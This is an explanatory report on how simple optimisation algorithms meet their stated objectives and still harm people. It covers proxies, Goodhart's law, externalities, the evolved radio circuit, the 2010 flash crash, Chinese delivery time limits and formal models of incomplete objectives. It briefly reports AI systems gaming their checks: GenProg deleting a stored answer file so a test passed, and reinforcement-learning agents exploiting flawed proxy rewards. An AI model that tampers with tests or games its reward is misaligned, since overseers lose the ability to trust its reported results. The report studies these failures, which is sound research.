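# How simple optimisation algorithms meet their objectives and still harm people

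## What does it mean for an algorithm to succeed and still do harm?

An optimisation algorithm searches a set of options for the one that scores highest on some measure. Companies and public bodies use these algorithms to order the posts in a social media feed, set the price of a hotel room, pick which advertisement a visitor sees and decide which patients get extra care. An algorithm can find the highest-scoring option and still leave people worse off, because the measure leaves out something they care about.

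Even a simple algorithm can meet its objective and still do harm. A rule as simple as one that compares two versions of a web page can do so if the system it acts on, such as a crowd of readers, a market or a hospital, has features its designers didn't take into account.

### Optimisers, objectives and proxies

*Limits of Optimization* (Carissimo and Korecki, 2023) defines optimisation as choosing, from a set of options M, an option x such that f(x) ≥ f(m) for every m in M. M contains the options as the designer has modelled them, and f ranks them from worst to best. The definition does not specify how to search, so it covers both a neural network with billions of parameters and a shopkeeper who tries three window displays and keeps the one that sold most. In practice, few searches reach the best option, so "optimiser" here means any process that searches among options and keeps those that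 score higher.

The objective is the measure f, the number that someone has chosen for the optimiser to raise or lower, such as a website's click count. A proxy is an objective that stands in for something harder to measure, as an exam mark stands in for what a student has learned. Rudner and Toner (2021) write in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a brief for policymakers, that designers of machine learning systems can rarely avoid proxies, because the usual methods force them to write down a simplified version of what they want. Suppose someone wants a robot to carry a mug across a room quickly without breaking anything. The designer writes a formula that rewards the robot for keeping its distance from other objects and penalises it for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong place. The designer finds out what the formula missed only when the robot runs.

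This report often refers to two simple optimisers. An A/B test shows two versions of something to random groups of people and keeps the one that scores better. For example, a news site shows half its readers one headline and half another, then uses the one that drew more clicks. A bandit, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine, keeps trying several options but shifts towards those that have scored best so far. With five headlines, it would show most readers the current leader and a few readers the other four, in case the leader was ahead by luck.

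Both algorithms are simple, meaning that the rule is short and contains little or no model of the world. A basic headline test counts clicks and records nothing else about the readers. The readers are a complex environment because they talk to each other, change their habits, and respond to what they see in ways that nobody at the news site has written down. Anything that matters to them but isn't counted, such as whether the headline left them with a true belief, is an unmeasured feature.

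The best-known warning about proxies is Goodhart's law. In a 1975 article on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once a government uses it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern put the law in its popular form in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Carissimo and Korecki give the example of the SAT, the American college admissions test. Because the score matters, students practise the format of the test or cheat, and those whose families can pay for tutoring gain most, so the score comes to reflect wealth as well as skill. Rudner and Toner describe a captive dolphin in Mississippi whose handlers rewarded it with fish for bringing them litter. The dolphin began to store litter in a corner of its habitat and bring them small pieces torn from it, which earned it more fish.

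Goodhart's law is an adage, and it can't be used to predict how fast a measure will become unreliable or whether the damage will outweigh the gain. Some proxies still work well when optimised. Rudner and Toner point out that in image recognition, "misclassify as few of these training pictures as possible" has been a good enough proxy for "recognise any picture correctly".

### Failures of other kinds

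In this report, a successful but harmful outcome is a result that meets the objective as written but leaves some people worse off than a stated alternative would have. It can look like a bug, a bad forecast or a rigged score, but it is none of these.

A pricing program that misplaces a decimal point and sells televisions for £4 has malfunctioned. Customers are delighted, but profit collapses, and the program has failed at the task its owner set. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom*, classify bugs and fragile code as implementation problems, and note that some researchers do not regard such failures as a matter of an AI system's goals.

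In a prediction error, the code works and the objective is right, but the forecast is wrong. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, recount what happened when investors applied Harry Markowitz's method for choosing a mix of assets. It did worse than human judgement, and worse even than splitting the money equally. The assets with the highest expected returns were systematically those with the largest measurement errors, so the optimiser filled the portfolio with assets whose returns had been mismeasured. Nothing in the calculation would have revealed the errors because, as Carissimo and Korecki observe, the mathematics of optimisation does not break down when someone applies it to an inaccurate model of the world.

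Then there is tampering, where the score rises because something has interfered with the instrument. GenProg, a program that repairs other software by a kind of artificial evolution, once faced a test that compared the repaired software's output with a stored file of correct answers. It deleted the file, and the test passed. Compare a feed that people click on a great deal. The clicks are real, and the counter has counted them correctly. (The dolphin sits close to the border, but the rule was fish for litter and the litter was real, so its objective was met in full.)

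The line between these categories is not always clear. Korinek and Balwit imagine a developer, Ted, who builds a program to screen job applicants and removes race from the data to keep it fair. The program infers race from names, addresses and schools, and produces the bias he was trying to avoid. They call this an implementation failure. Rudner and Toner describe a similar, real tool built by Amazon and treat it as a case of the wrong objective. Both readings are reasonable, and the choice between them depends on what one takes the objective to have been, so it helps to settle that first.

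### Three questions to put to a case

1. What was the objective, and did the algorithm meet it?
2. Whom did the result harm, and compared with what alternative?
3. What shows that the optimisation caused the harm?

Amazon's tool, for example, rated applicants' résumés from one to five stars. Its engineers had trained it on the résumés of people Amazon had hired before, so its objective, as written, was to give high ratings to applicants who resembled past hires, and it met that objective. After several months the engineers discovered that it was marking down résumés with words such as "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", because it had learned the gender imbalance in Amazon's own hiring.

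Whether Amazon's résumé-rating tool harmed women depends on the comparison. Women lost out compared with a rating that tracked ability, but they may have lost little compared with being judged by the recruiters whose past choices the tool had copied, since the imbalance was already there. The evidence linking a résumé's wording to its rating is about as direct as such evidence gets, but Rudner and Toner say it is unclear how far Amazon used the tool in practice, so we can't tell from their account how many women missed an interview because of it.

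Whether an algorithm counts as harmful often depends, more than people notice, on what it is compared with. A feed ranked by clicks might be worse for its readers than the same posts in date order, but better for them than no feed. Two people who disagree about whether the feed harms its readers may both be right if they are comparing it with different alternatives.

Causation is usually the hardest thing to establish. People quarrelled online before anyone ranked their posts, and a harm that appears alongside an algorithm may have another cause. The cleanest evidence comes from an experiment that changes only the objective, for a random group of people. Simulations provide weaker evidence. Laufer and colleagues discuss PredPol, a commercial program that used historical crime data to recommend where police should patrol. Critics accused it of amplifying old biases, and researchers then used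 models of repeated decisions to explain how that could happen. In these models, the program sends officers to districts where police have recorded crime, the officers record more crime there, and the program uses the new records to send them back. Such a model shows that this loop is possible, but not how much of any city's policing it accounts for.

### Wishes, genies and missing variables

This idea predates most of the software. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) compared automatic machines to the magic of folk tales, which grants wishes literally. His main example was W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes on a talisman for £200. Soon afterwards, an official from his son's factory comes to tell him that the machinery has killed the boy and that the company is sending £200 as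 a consolation.

Wiener had learning machines in mind, such as the draughts program that could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. He imagined one trained on war games whose rules for victory did not match what the country wanted, and which might win "on points" while sacrificing national survival. But another of his examples involves no learning. Someone programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity, and it makes so many unsaleable bottles that the owner goes bankrupt before he learns he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener was partly worried about speed. If people cannot step in before the machine has finished, he wrote, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really desire and not "merely a colorful imitation of it".

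In *Of myths and moonshine*, a comment on Edge.org, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) describes a system that optimises over n variables when its objective depends on only k of them, with k smaller than n. He writes that the system will often set the remaining variables to extreme values, and that if people care about one of those variables, they may find the solution highly undesirable.

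Suppose a courier firm's scheduling program controls the order of stops and the length of drivers' breaks, and its objective is to maximise the number of parcels delivered per day. The objective gives breaks no value of their own, and each minute cut from a break allows a few more deliveries, so the program keeps shortening breaks until it reaches a hard limit, such as zero or the legal minimum. Leaving a feature out of the objective is dangerous when sacrificing that feature raises the score. The colour of the vans is also left out, but we should not expect extreme colours, because colour does not affect the number of parcels delivered.

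The word "often" in Russell's claim is therefore important. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, points out that the claim is not obviously true when the system only has to bring its variables to certain plausible values, rather than push any of them as far as it will go. Researchers have since proved a theorem similar to Russell's claim, under stated conditions.

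Russell was writing about very capable machines. In the passage reproduced in AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell’s description of AI risk*, he described the danger as "the ability to make high-quality decisions". Yet intelligence does not appear in the argument about n and k. DialecticEel (2022), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, argued in *Misalignment Harms Can Be Caused by Low Intelligence Systems* that even tools as basic as A/B tests can do severe harm when companies use them to increase engagement, meaning recorded activity such as clicks and return visits.

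### Failed proxies and externalities

Wiener's factory owner ruins himself, while the courier firm does well and its drivers suffer. Korinek and Balwit illustrate the difference between these problems with two almost identical stories.

In a hypothetical example, Mark builds a recommendation model that succeeds in maximising engagement on a social network but also increases political polarisation. The same code could be involved in two different kinds of failure, depending on how Mark responds. If he is dismayed to learn of the polarisation, Korinek and Balwit call it a failure of direct alignment, which concerns whether a system serves its operator's goals. If he finds out and does not change course, they call it a failure of social alignment, which concerns whether the system serves the goals of society, including everyone it affects.

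An algorithm can meet its written objective and still do harm in two ways. The objective may differ from what the deployer wanted, in which case the proxy has failed. Or the deployer may get exactly what it wanted while harming other people, which economists call an externality. Pollution is the textbook case. Korinek and Balwit define an externality as an effect on others without their agreement and without compensation from whoever benefits. They do not think every externality should be eliminated, only that someone should weigh it, and a system that creates a lot of value while displacing some jobs may still be worth having.

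Harm to the users of a free app is hard to classify as either a proxy failure or an externality. If the company wanted to make users happier and got compulsive scrolling instead, its proxy failed. If it only ever wanted advertising revenue, the same scrolling looks more like an externality, although the users did sign up. It is often hard to tell from outside which aim the company had, and companies have an obvious reason to say they wanted to make users happier.

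### Is an externality the algorithm's failure?

One can fairly object that the unmoved Mark's story has nothing to do with algorithms. A firm used a tool to make a profit and succeeded, as firms did before with ledgers and travelling salesmen. When a factory pollutes, people don't usually say that its boiler has malfunctioned.

Some of the technical literature makes the same distinctions. Korinek and Balwit quote the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's definition, under which an AI is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants, and they note that the operator may want something bad for others. Rudner and Toner likewise set aside malicious or indifferent designers, whose objectives may be perfectly well specified. Harming others is also not always wrong. When one company improves its system and takes customers from a rival, the rival suffers a large loss, but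 society generally permits this so long as consumers benefit and the company obeys the law.

The objection is right that the code has no defect to repair, but the reply concerns an earlier step, specifying the objective. Laufer and colleagues argue that this step "immediately invokes values judgements", and they give the example of a city that needs public transport. The city can hire private companies, which will maximise profit subject to a contractual minimum of service in poor districts, or it can run the buses itself and maximise access subject to a budget. Both arrangements take account of money and access, but they swap which is the objective and which is the constraint. Either timetable could be optimal for its objective, yet the poor districts may end up with very different services.

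Calling a decision optimal does not justify it. Laufer and colleagues point out that swapping "maximise" for "minimise" gives another optimal answer with the opposite effect, and that with enough freedom in choosing the goal and the permitted options, any decision can be the solution to some optimisation problem. Carissimo and Korecki reach the same conclusion through philosophy. Someone must choose the objective, f, before the calculation starts, and that choice is a value judgement that calculation cannot supply. Kloumann and Tygert (2020) argue in *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective* that a single number for a machine to maximise is never neutral and should not be the only thing it pursues.

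This argument rules out the excuse that the algorithm merely found the best answer, but it does not show that any particular choice of objective was wrong. A firm that prefers profit has made a value judgement that most people accept most of the time. Showing that a choice was wrong requires a standard for what is bad for society, and no complete standard exists. Korinek and Balwit cite the economist Kenneth Arrow's result that no general method, short of letting one person dictate, can combine individual preferences into a consistent ranking of all social choices. They instead use a partial ranking, based on matters on which nearly everyone agrees, such as saving lives or not discriminating against minorities. An algorithm that goes against these is socially misaligned on their definition. On many other matters, people disagree about what the algorithm should have done.

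An optimiser may also differ from a salesman because the manager who sets its target is less likely to know how the target is met. A manager who cancels her drivers' breaks knows she has done it, but one who sets a program to increase parcels per day may never find out that it has cut the breaks. Wiener made the general point in 1960, when he wrote that automation removes from designers and operators an effective understanding of many of the steps by which a machine reaches its conclusions. The difference is one of degree, since bosses have long set sales targets and avoided asking how their staff met them.

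### Who answers for it

For a malfunction or a bad forecast, responsibility follows the usual rules for shoddy work. Harm from a failed proxy is closer to negligence. The deployer did not want the result, so its responsibility depends on whether it should have foreseen it. Laufer and colleagues accept that some consequences are unforeseeable, but argue that each documented failure can inform the standard of care for later deployers. A company could plead ignorance if it was the first to discover that optimising for clicks promotes outrage, but not if it was the tenth.

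When the harm is an externality, the deployer has no reason of its own to change anything, so the remedy has to come from outside. Korinek and Balwit say that someone should enforce existing norms if the operator is breaking them, and write new ones if the operator has produced a new kind of harm that existing norms do not cover. Rules have a weakness, though, because, as Laufer and colleagues note, an optimiser's solutions tend to fall right at the limit a constraint sets. If the law requires a housing developer to include some rent-stabilised flats, the profit-maximising plan may contain exactly the legal minimum.

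Letting a machine decide does not clearly free the deployer from responsibility. Carissimo and Korecki consider someone who leaves even the choice of goal to an oracle, to chance or to some future AI. They argue that this person is not clearly free of responsibility either, because they chose to hand the decision over.

Examining an algorithm is not enough to tell whether its designer was negligent or intended the harm. Laufer and colleagues imagine a shirt maker whose program minimises the cost of cloth and recommends a new supplier, a factory with dangerous working conditions. Leaving those conditions out of the program was careless if the designer did not know about them and deliberate if the designer did. The program is identical either way, so the evidence has to come from internal emails, test results and the dates on which people read them. The dates matter because negligence can turn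 into intent, as it does if Mark is dismayed by what his model does but leaves it running.

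## How can a simple algorithm find a solution nobody foresaw?

A one-line search rule can find a solution its author never imagined. An option's score depends on the environment, and the search works whether or not anyone understands why an option scores well. If the designer has considered only part of the environment, the search will sometimes find a solution that uses the rest.

A simple algorithm can find a solution nobody foresaw because its environment contains things the designer did not list, reacts to what the algorithm does, or includes people who change their habits.

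### A circuit that worked as a radio

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to make an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate. Engineers normally set the timing with capacitors, but Layzell wanted to do without them. He plugged ten transistors into a board of electronic switches so that a computer could wire them together in a vast number of ways. A genetic algorithm, a search method loosely modelled on natural selection, tested wirings on the physical board, kept the high scorers and combined them to make new ones.

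The target was 25,000 cycles per second. For each wiring the computer took 20 readings over two milliseconds and calculated

score = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

Here a is the average strength of the output, f is its average frequency, f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest frequencies among the readings, and k is a constant. The fraction equals 1 when the frequency is steady and gets smaller when it varies. The last bracket is largest when f equals the target. A circuit with a frequency below 60 cycles per second scored only a.

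Transistors wired at random almost never oscillate, so a search that rewarded only oscillation would have had nothing to select at the start. Layzell therefore included the *a* term, which rewarded a strong output even when it was just noise.

In 10 of 20 runs, the search produced real oscillators, within 1% of the target. But some circuits scored highly without oscillating stably. An oscilloscope showed a weak signal whose frequency jumped about. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio waves from computers in the laboratory. The copper tracks of the circuit board served as an aerial.

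No single step towards the solution needed insight. A circuit that amplifies noise scores higher than a silent one, so amplifiers spread through the population. In a room full of computers, an amplifier that happens to connect to a length of track will output some of their signals. A signal only had to hold steady for two milliseconds to earn points for frequency. This order of events is a reconstruction, but selection only requires that each change raise the score, and each of these changes would have done so.

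Even the real oscillators depended on their surroundings. Some stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. A computer simulation failed to oscillate, even with all the stray capacitance the experimenters expected. Bird and Layzell argue that no simulation could realistically have produced the radio, because a programmer has to specify in advance how a circuit and its surroundings can interact. By the same reasoning, a company that tests an optimiser only against its own model of its customers won't see solutions that depend on what the model omits.

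The meter correctly measured a real signal, but the formula gave points for something other than oscillation. The radio hurt nobody, and unlike the program that deleted its answer file, it did not involve tampering.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Markets respond to the algorithms that trade in them, unlike the laboratory's computers, which did not change their signals in response to the circuit. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a mutual fund group set out to sell 75,000 "E-mini" contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in share prices. E-minis are futures that track the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. Staff of two American regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, investigated and released their main findings that September in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

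The fund group used a simple automated program that sold at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. This is sensible on most days. Heavy trading usually means there are plenty of buyers, so volume is a reasonable guide to how much the market can absorb.

However, the program's own sales count towards the volume. By itself this makes little difference. If everyone else trades 100,000 contracts a minute, the program settles at about 9,900 a minute instead of 9,000. The trouble starts when the buyers are short-term traders who quickly sell on what they have bought. Suppose other people's trading comes to B contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells then changes hands r more times within the minute. The program's sales settle at

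s = 0.09B / (1 − 0.09(1 + r))

With r = 0, s is about 10% of B. With r = 5, it is about 20%. Once r passes about 10, the formula has no sensible solution, and sales grow every minute until something else stops them. Nobody has measured r for that afternoon, and real traders don't behave so regularly, but the arithmetic shows how a rule with one number in it can respond to its own effects and amplify them.

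The short-term traders could not have held what they bought for long. In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined every E-mini trade by account for that day and the three before it. They found that the accounts that specialised in buying and reselling within the day never held more than 6,000 contracts in total, while 75,000 were for sale. The fastest of these traders, the high-frequency traders, did not change how they traded when prices fell.

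According to the regulators, the program started at 2:32 p.m. and had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, as prices fell rapidly. By then buyers' standing offers covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds, and prices steadied. But the damage had already spread to individual shares and funds. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels, many of them for small investors. By 3:08 the E-mini had almost returned to its earlier price.

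CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, disputed this account of the selling program's importance. It said that the 75,000 contracts made up 1.3% of the day's volume, that the program sold more than half of them while prices were rising, and that the fund group accounted for less than 5% of sales during the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall. The regulators did not name the seller. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported that it was widely believed to be Waddell & Reed, an asset manager in Kansas, which said it was one of possibly 250 firms trading the contract and had not meant to disrupt the market.

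CME Group had an interest in showing that its market worked properly, but its figures are consistent with the regulators' account. A rule based on the previous minute's volume will lag when volume surges, so we would expect a share below 9%. Total volume is also a poor way to judge the sale's size, because it counts the same contract again each time a short-term trader passes it on. A better comparison is with the 6,000 contracts that those traders were willing to hold between them, and by that measure the sale was enormous.

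The sales during the recovery are harder to dismiss. If the market could absorb some 40,000 contracts while prices rose, the selling can't have been enough on its own to make them fall. The regulators themselves mention unusual volatility and thinning liquidity that day. Menkveld and Yueshen, in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, offer what they call suggestive evidence for another contributing cause, a breakdown in the trading that normally keeps prices aligned across markets. The program very probably contributed to the crash, but how much is unsettled.

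The program met its objective by selling all 75,000 contracts in about twenty minutes. But its owner may not have been pleased with the result. Menkveld and Yueshen point out that a crash of this kind can be extremely costly for a large seller who relies on a single market.

### Delivery times that shrank as couriers sped up

In September 2020 the Chinese magazine *Renwu* published a six-month investigation of food delivery, which the collective Chuang (2020) translated into English. A former station manager for Meituan, the largest platform, said the system had allowed up to an hour for a three-kilometre delivery in 2016, 45 minutes in 2017 and 38 minutes in 2018. Across the industry, the average delivery time fell by ten minutes between 2016 and 2019.

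The riders' own speed helped to tighten the time limits. A freelance rider who arrived a minute late could lose half the fee, so riders sped, ran red lights and rode against the traffic, and the system recorded how quickly they arrived. According to Caixin Global (2020), they raced to meet time goals "only to see them reduced the next time around".

The platforms keep their formulas secret, but a very simple one could produce this. Suppose each month's limit is the time that 97% of last month's deliveries met. Riders aim to arrive a few minutes early to be safe, so that time falls and the next month's limit is shorter. This repeats until riders cannot go any faster. The data include arrival times but not traffic violations, so a delivery that broke three traffic laws looks like proof that the journey can be done in 26 minutes. One rider in Shanghai estimated that obeying every traffic law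 would halve the number of orders he could deliver.

Customers also adapted to faster deliveries. A man in Shanghai told *Renwu* that he used to watch a 45-minute television episode while he waited for his food. After deliveries settled at 26 minutes, he found a wait of just over half an hour unbearable and rang the rider five times.

Sun Ping, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences who had been in contact with nearly a hundred riders, called their traffic violations an "inverse algorithm". She told *Renwu* that the shrinking time limits must be the most important cause of the rise in accidents. The magazine's police figures include 196 accidents involving riders in Chengdu in 2018, with 155 casualties, but they don't include the number of trips. Orders were growing quickly, so accidents would have risen even if each trip had stayed as safe as before. The riders' testimony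 is strong evidence that time limits led to dangerous riding, but it doesn't show how many of the injuries were caused by those limits.

It is also unclear how much of the tightening was automatic, because managers were also pushing for faster deliveries. The station manager remembered three notices from Meituan telling stations to speed up, and the company's founder was boasting of 28-minute deliveries in 2016.

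The platforms promised changes almost at once. Sixth Tone reported that Ele.me, Meituan's main rival, would stop punishing couriers with good records for late deliveries, and that Meituan would add an eight-minute buffer. Fines ended more slowly; the journalist 赵 (2026) reports in *骑手超时罚款退场！18家平台完成算法协商* that Meituan began to drop them for full-time riders in 2022, and in December 2024 started a trial in Quanzhou that docked late freelance riders points instead of money. In March 2026 the national trade union federation, with the labour ministry and business associations, issued guidelines for negotiating over platforms' algorithms. By 10 November, 18 companies had signed agreements covering more than 25 million workers. Meituan and Taobao Flash Sale, the successor to Ele.me, have both ended deductions for lateness.

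Other reforms change the delivery time limit. Xinhua's *From algorithms to social protection* (2026) describes a scheme, launched in parts of Suzhou in July 2026, in which the app records how long a rider waits at red lights and adds that time back to the limit. Customers increasingly see a delivery window instead of an exact time. Meituan also logs riders out once they have spent 12 hours carrying orders, according to 云飞's *美团推进算法治理优化* (2026). In 2025 the company spent 70 million yuan on rewards for obeying traffic rules.

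Some evidence suggests that the fines had achieved little. *算法治理落地！美团、淘宝闪购全面取消超时扣款* (2026), from the Ningbo news site 中国宁波网, reports that late orders rose by only about 0.8% in some trial cities after the fines ended, while complaints fell by 12%. It does not say who collected these figures, and it gives none for accidents, which are the harm at issue. One rider said he no longer panics at a red light, though another said he would still like five or ten more minutes per order. Meituan riders can also lose points, and those who lose too many have to take training or stop accepting orders for a while.

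### A worked example with three notifications

Platforms and markets are too complex for anyone to trace every step, so an invented example is useful. In this one, an app uses a bandit algorithm to choose among three styles of notification. The algorithm's objective is the share of notifications that people open.

| Style | Opened | Sleep lost per message |
|---|---|---|
| Morning summary | 4% | 0 minutes |
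| Evening reminder | 7% | 0.5 minutes |
| Bedtime alert | 9% | 3 minutes |

The bandit sends a random style 10% of the time to keep testing, and otherwise sends the style with the highest open rate so far. At first it has no data, so it sends each style about equally often. During this stage, people open 6.7% of messages and lose an average of 1.2 minutes of sleep per message. About 1,500 messages of each style are usually enough to distinguish a 9% open rate from a 7% one, and a large app can send that many in minutes.

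From then on the bedtime alert gets the whole 90%, plus a third of the random 10%, or about 93% of all messages. Opens rise to 8.8%. Lost sleep rises to 2.8 minutes per message, which the bandit never records. For every thousand messages, the app gains 21 opens and its users lose an extra 1,650 minutes of sleep, which is well over an hour for each extra open.

If the bandit had always sent the evening reminder, 7% would have been opened, and each reminder would have shortened sleep by half a minute. Most people who saw the whole table would probably choose that option, but the bandit has only the column for opens.

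### Where the cleverness lies

A person had to think of the bedtime alert, because the bandit algorithm did not generate it. This need for human input is the main point of dispute over how much harm a simple algorithm can do.

In the 2022 post on simple tools, DialecticEel offered a rough formula for a company's effect on a person:

total effect ≈ average effect per unit of exposure × total exposure

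Neither factor depends directly on how sophisticated the algorithm is. Social media has high exposure because people spend hours on it. The effect per hour depends largely on how potent the available content is. DialecticEel imagines a text so persuasive that everyone who reads it sells their possessions and gives the money to a company called MegaCorp. To maximise profits, MegaCorp's recommendation algorithm would only have to show people that text. No such text may exist, but if a platform gives wide reach to whatever serves its objective, people have a reason to try to write one, just as creators adapt their work once they learn what a feed promotes.

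The commenter Dagon objected that this assumes the hard part is already done. Clinical trials were the argument's example of simple statistics with large effects on health, but Dagon replied that a trial is a tiny part of developing a treatment. Most of the work is finding something worth testing, which takes complex networks, many of them human brains. Dagon thought that creating the MegaCorp text would likewise almost certainly require a complex model, and that each victim might need a new text.

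DialecticEel conceded that inventing a drug is far more complex than deciding which drug to give, but argued that the decision still drives the outcome. If one text worked on everybody, a bandit algorithm would be enough to pick it, and if no such text existed, people would have a reason to write one.

Both are partly right, and much of their disagreement is over what counts as the algorithm. Dagon's point means that a bandit with only three dull messages can do little damage however long it runs. But the intelligence that supplies a platform's options can come from outside it. A million inventive people can compete to satisfy a crude selection rule, and the rule still determines which of their inventions spread. The formula is only a sketch. Nobody has measured its terms, and multiplying them ignores the possibility that one message changes how a person responds to the next.

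DialecticEel accepts that a highly intelligent recommender that remembers each user could build up stronger effects over time. Another commenter, the gears to ascension, agreed with the main argument but warned against underestimating how much worse things would be if the recommender were dramatically smarter than its viewers and could anticipate what each of them might want to do next, then offer a subtly corrupted version of it.

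### What greater capability adds

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested what happens when a more capable optimiser pursues a flawed proxy. They used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward, in four simulated settings: road traffic, a COVID outbreak, insulin treatment for a diabetic patient and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine proxy rewards and compared each with a "true" reward that the agents were not trained on. Then they varied the agents' capability, mainly by making their neural networks larger.

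In five of the nine cases, more capable agents did worse on the true reward, and in four of those five the decline was sudden. In one simulation, cars joined a motorway from a slip road. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded a high average speed. Small neural networks let the cars merge, which slowed the traffic slightly. Larger networks kept the merging cars stopped on the slip road. The cars already on the motorway were far more numerous and no longer had to slow down, so the average speed rose. The average journey time rose too, because the stopped cars never finished their journeys. Anyone who had watched only the smaller networks would have had little warning of this.

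A designer can't reliably avoid this by checking that the proxy and the true reward usually rise and fall together. That check would have revealed the problem in the slip-road case, where the two were negatively correlated. In most of the other cases they were positively correlated, and some of the agents still drove the true reward down.

Greater capability did not always do harm. In one version of Riverraid, the proxy rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the ordinary game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points. In another version, larger networks did no harm but longer training did. Some of the failures are debatable. The larger insulin networks lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because the extra insulin cost more than the hospital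 visits it prevented, but a patient whose insurance covers the insulin might disagree.

These were small agents in simulators, and the results show what can happen more than how often it does. A later theoretical paper, *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), helps to explain the pattern. It treats a flawed reward as a mixture,

r = αq + (1 − α)s

where q is how acceptable an output really is, s is an irrelevant feature that happens to earn reward, and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on q. Selection pushes towards outputs where r is high, and q need not be high there.

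When α = 0.5, an honest answer with q = 0.8 and s = 0.2 gets a reward of 0.5, while a flashy answer with q = 0.5 and s = 0.9 gets 0.7. Picking between them at random gives an average q of 0.65. Suppose an optimiser instead picks each answer with a probability proportional to e^(r/λ), where a smaller λ means stronger optimisation. At λ = 1, it picks the flashy answer 55% of the time and average q falls to about 0.64. At λ = 0.1, with the same reward formula, it picks the flashy answer 88% of the time and average q falls to 0.54. If the honest answer had also been the flashier one, stronger optimisation would have raised average q.

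## When does maximising an incomplete objective leave people worse off?

Maximising an incomplete objective leaves people worse off when the optimiser can raise its score by reducing something the objective omits, and people value what they lose more than what they gain. Researchers have worked out conditions under which this must happen. The outcome depends on the objective, how well off people were at the start, and how far the omitted thing can fall.

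### A world with a budget

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the state of the world as a list of numbers, s = (s₁, …, s_L), each measuring a feature that people care about. True utility, U(s), measures how good the whole state is, and it rises whenever any feature rises. The optimiser maximises a proxy, Ũ, which depends on only J of the L features and rises with each of them.

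Two kinds of limit restrict the states the optimiser can reach. Each feature i has a minimum value, b_i, and the state s must satisfy a resource constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, where C increases with every feature. People can't have more of everything, because increasing one feature uses money, time or attention that could have gone to another.

Their example is a social media feed with four features: advertising revenue (A), engagement quality (B), content diversity (C) and community well-being (D). True utility is A + B + C + D. Users' attention and screen space are limited, which the model represents with the constraint A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100. Revenue is easy to measure, quality is harder, and well-being is extremely hard, so the company maximises A + B. In the simulation, true utility rises at first, levels off, and then falls below its starting value. The same happens when the company maximises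 any other pair of features.

Suppose that no feature can go below zero. The proxy is then highest when A and B are each about 7.1 and C and D are zero, which gives a true utility of about 14.1. The best possible feed has 5 of each feature, for a utility of 20. A feed that started with 2 of A, 2 of B, 6 of C and 6 of D had a utility of 16, so the optimiser has made it worse. These numbers are invented to illustrate how a loss can arise, and are not evidence that any real feed has suffered one.

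### Why omitted features fall to their floors

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem states that if the optimiser settles at a state s*, then

s*_k = b_k for every feature k that the proxy omits.

Maximising the proxy drives every unmeasured feature to its minimum. If an omitted feature is still above its minimum, the optimiser can lower it slightly without changing the proxy. Because every feature uses some of the budget, this frees some of it to increase a feature that the proxy includes, which raises the proxy. The proxy therefore can't be at its maximum while any omitted feature is above its minimum.

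The proof applies to trial-and-error search as well as to sophisticated planning, as long as the search keeps finding improvements until none are left.

The proof requires the omitted feature to compete with the measured ones for the budget. At the courier firm, breaks do this but the colour of the vans doesn't. Even breaks might stop competing at some point. If exhausted drivers deliver more slowly, cutting the last ten minutes of rest may reduce the number of parcels delivered, in which case the program will keep those ten minutes.

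The theorem also doesn't establish that anyone is worse off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that the final state "may not even be suboptimal". An omitted feature might matter very little, or the lowest level it can fall to might still be comfortable.

### Two features, worked through

The philosopher Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, examines the model with an example small enough to calculate by hand. People care about two features, say happiness (x) and beauty (y). Neither can go below zero, and the budget is

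2^x + 2^y ≤ 20.

True utility is x + y, where x and y are two features and y is beauty. Each extra unit of a feature costs twice as much as the one before. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone.

The best state splits the budget equally. Then 2^x = 10, so x and y are both about 3.32 and utility is about 6.64. Maximising only x drives y to zero. Then 2^x = 19, so x and utility are both about 4.25.

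The table follows a natural route from (3, 3) to that final state, in which the optimiser first uses the rest of the budget and then starts to cut y. The model doesn't specify which route the optimiser takes.

| Stage | x | y | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| Budget fully spent | 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| y cut to 2 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| y cut to 1 | 4.17 | 1.00 | 5.17 |
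| y cut to 0 | 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

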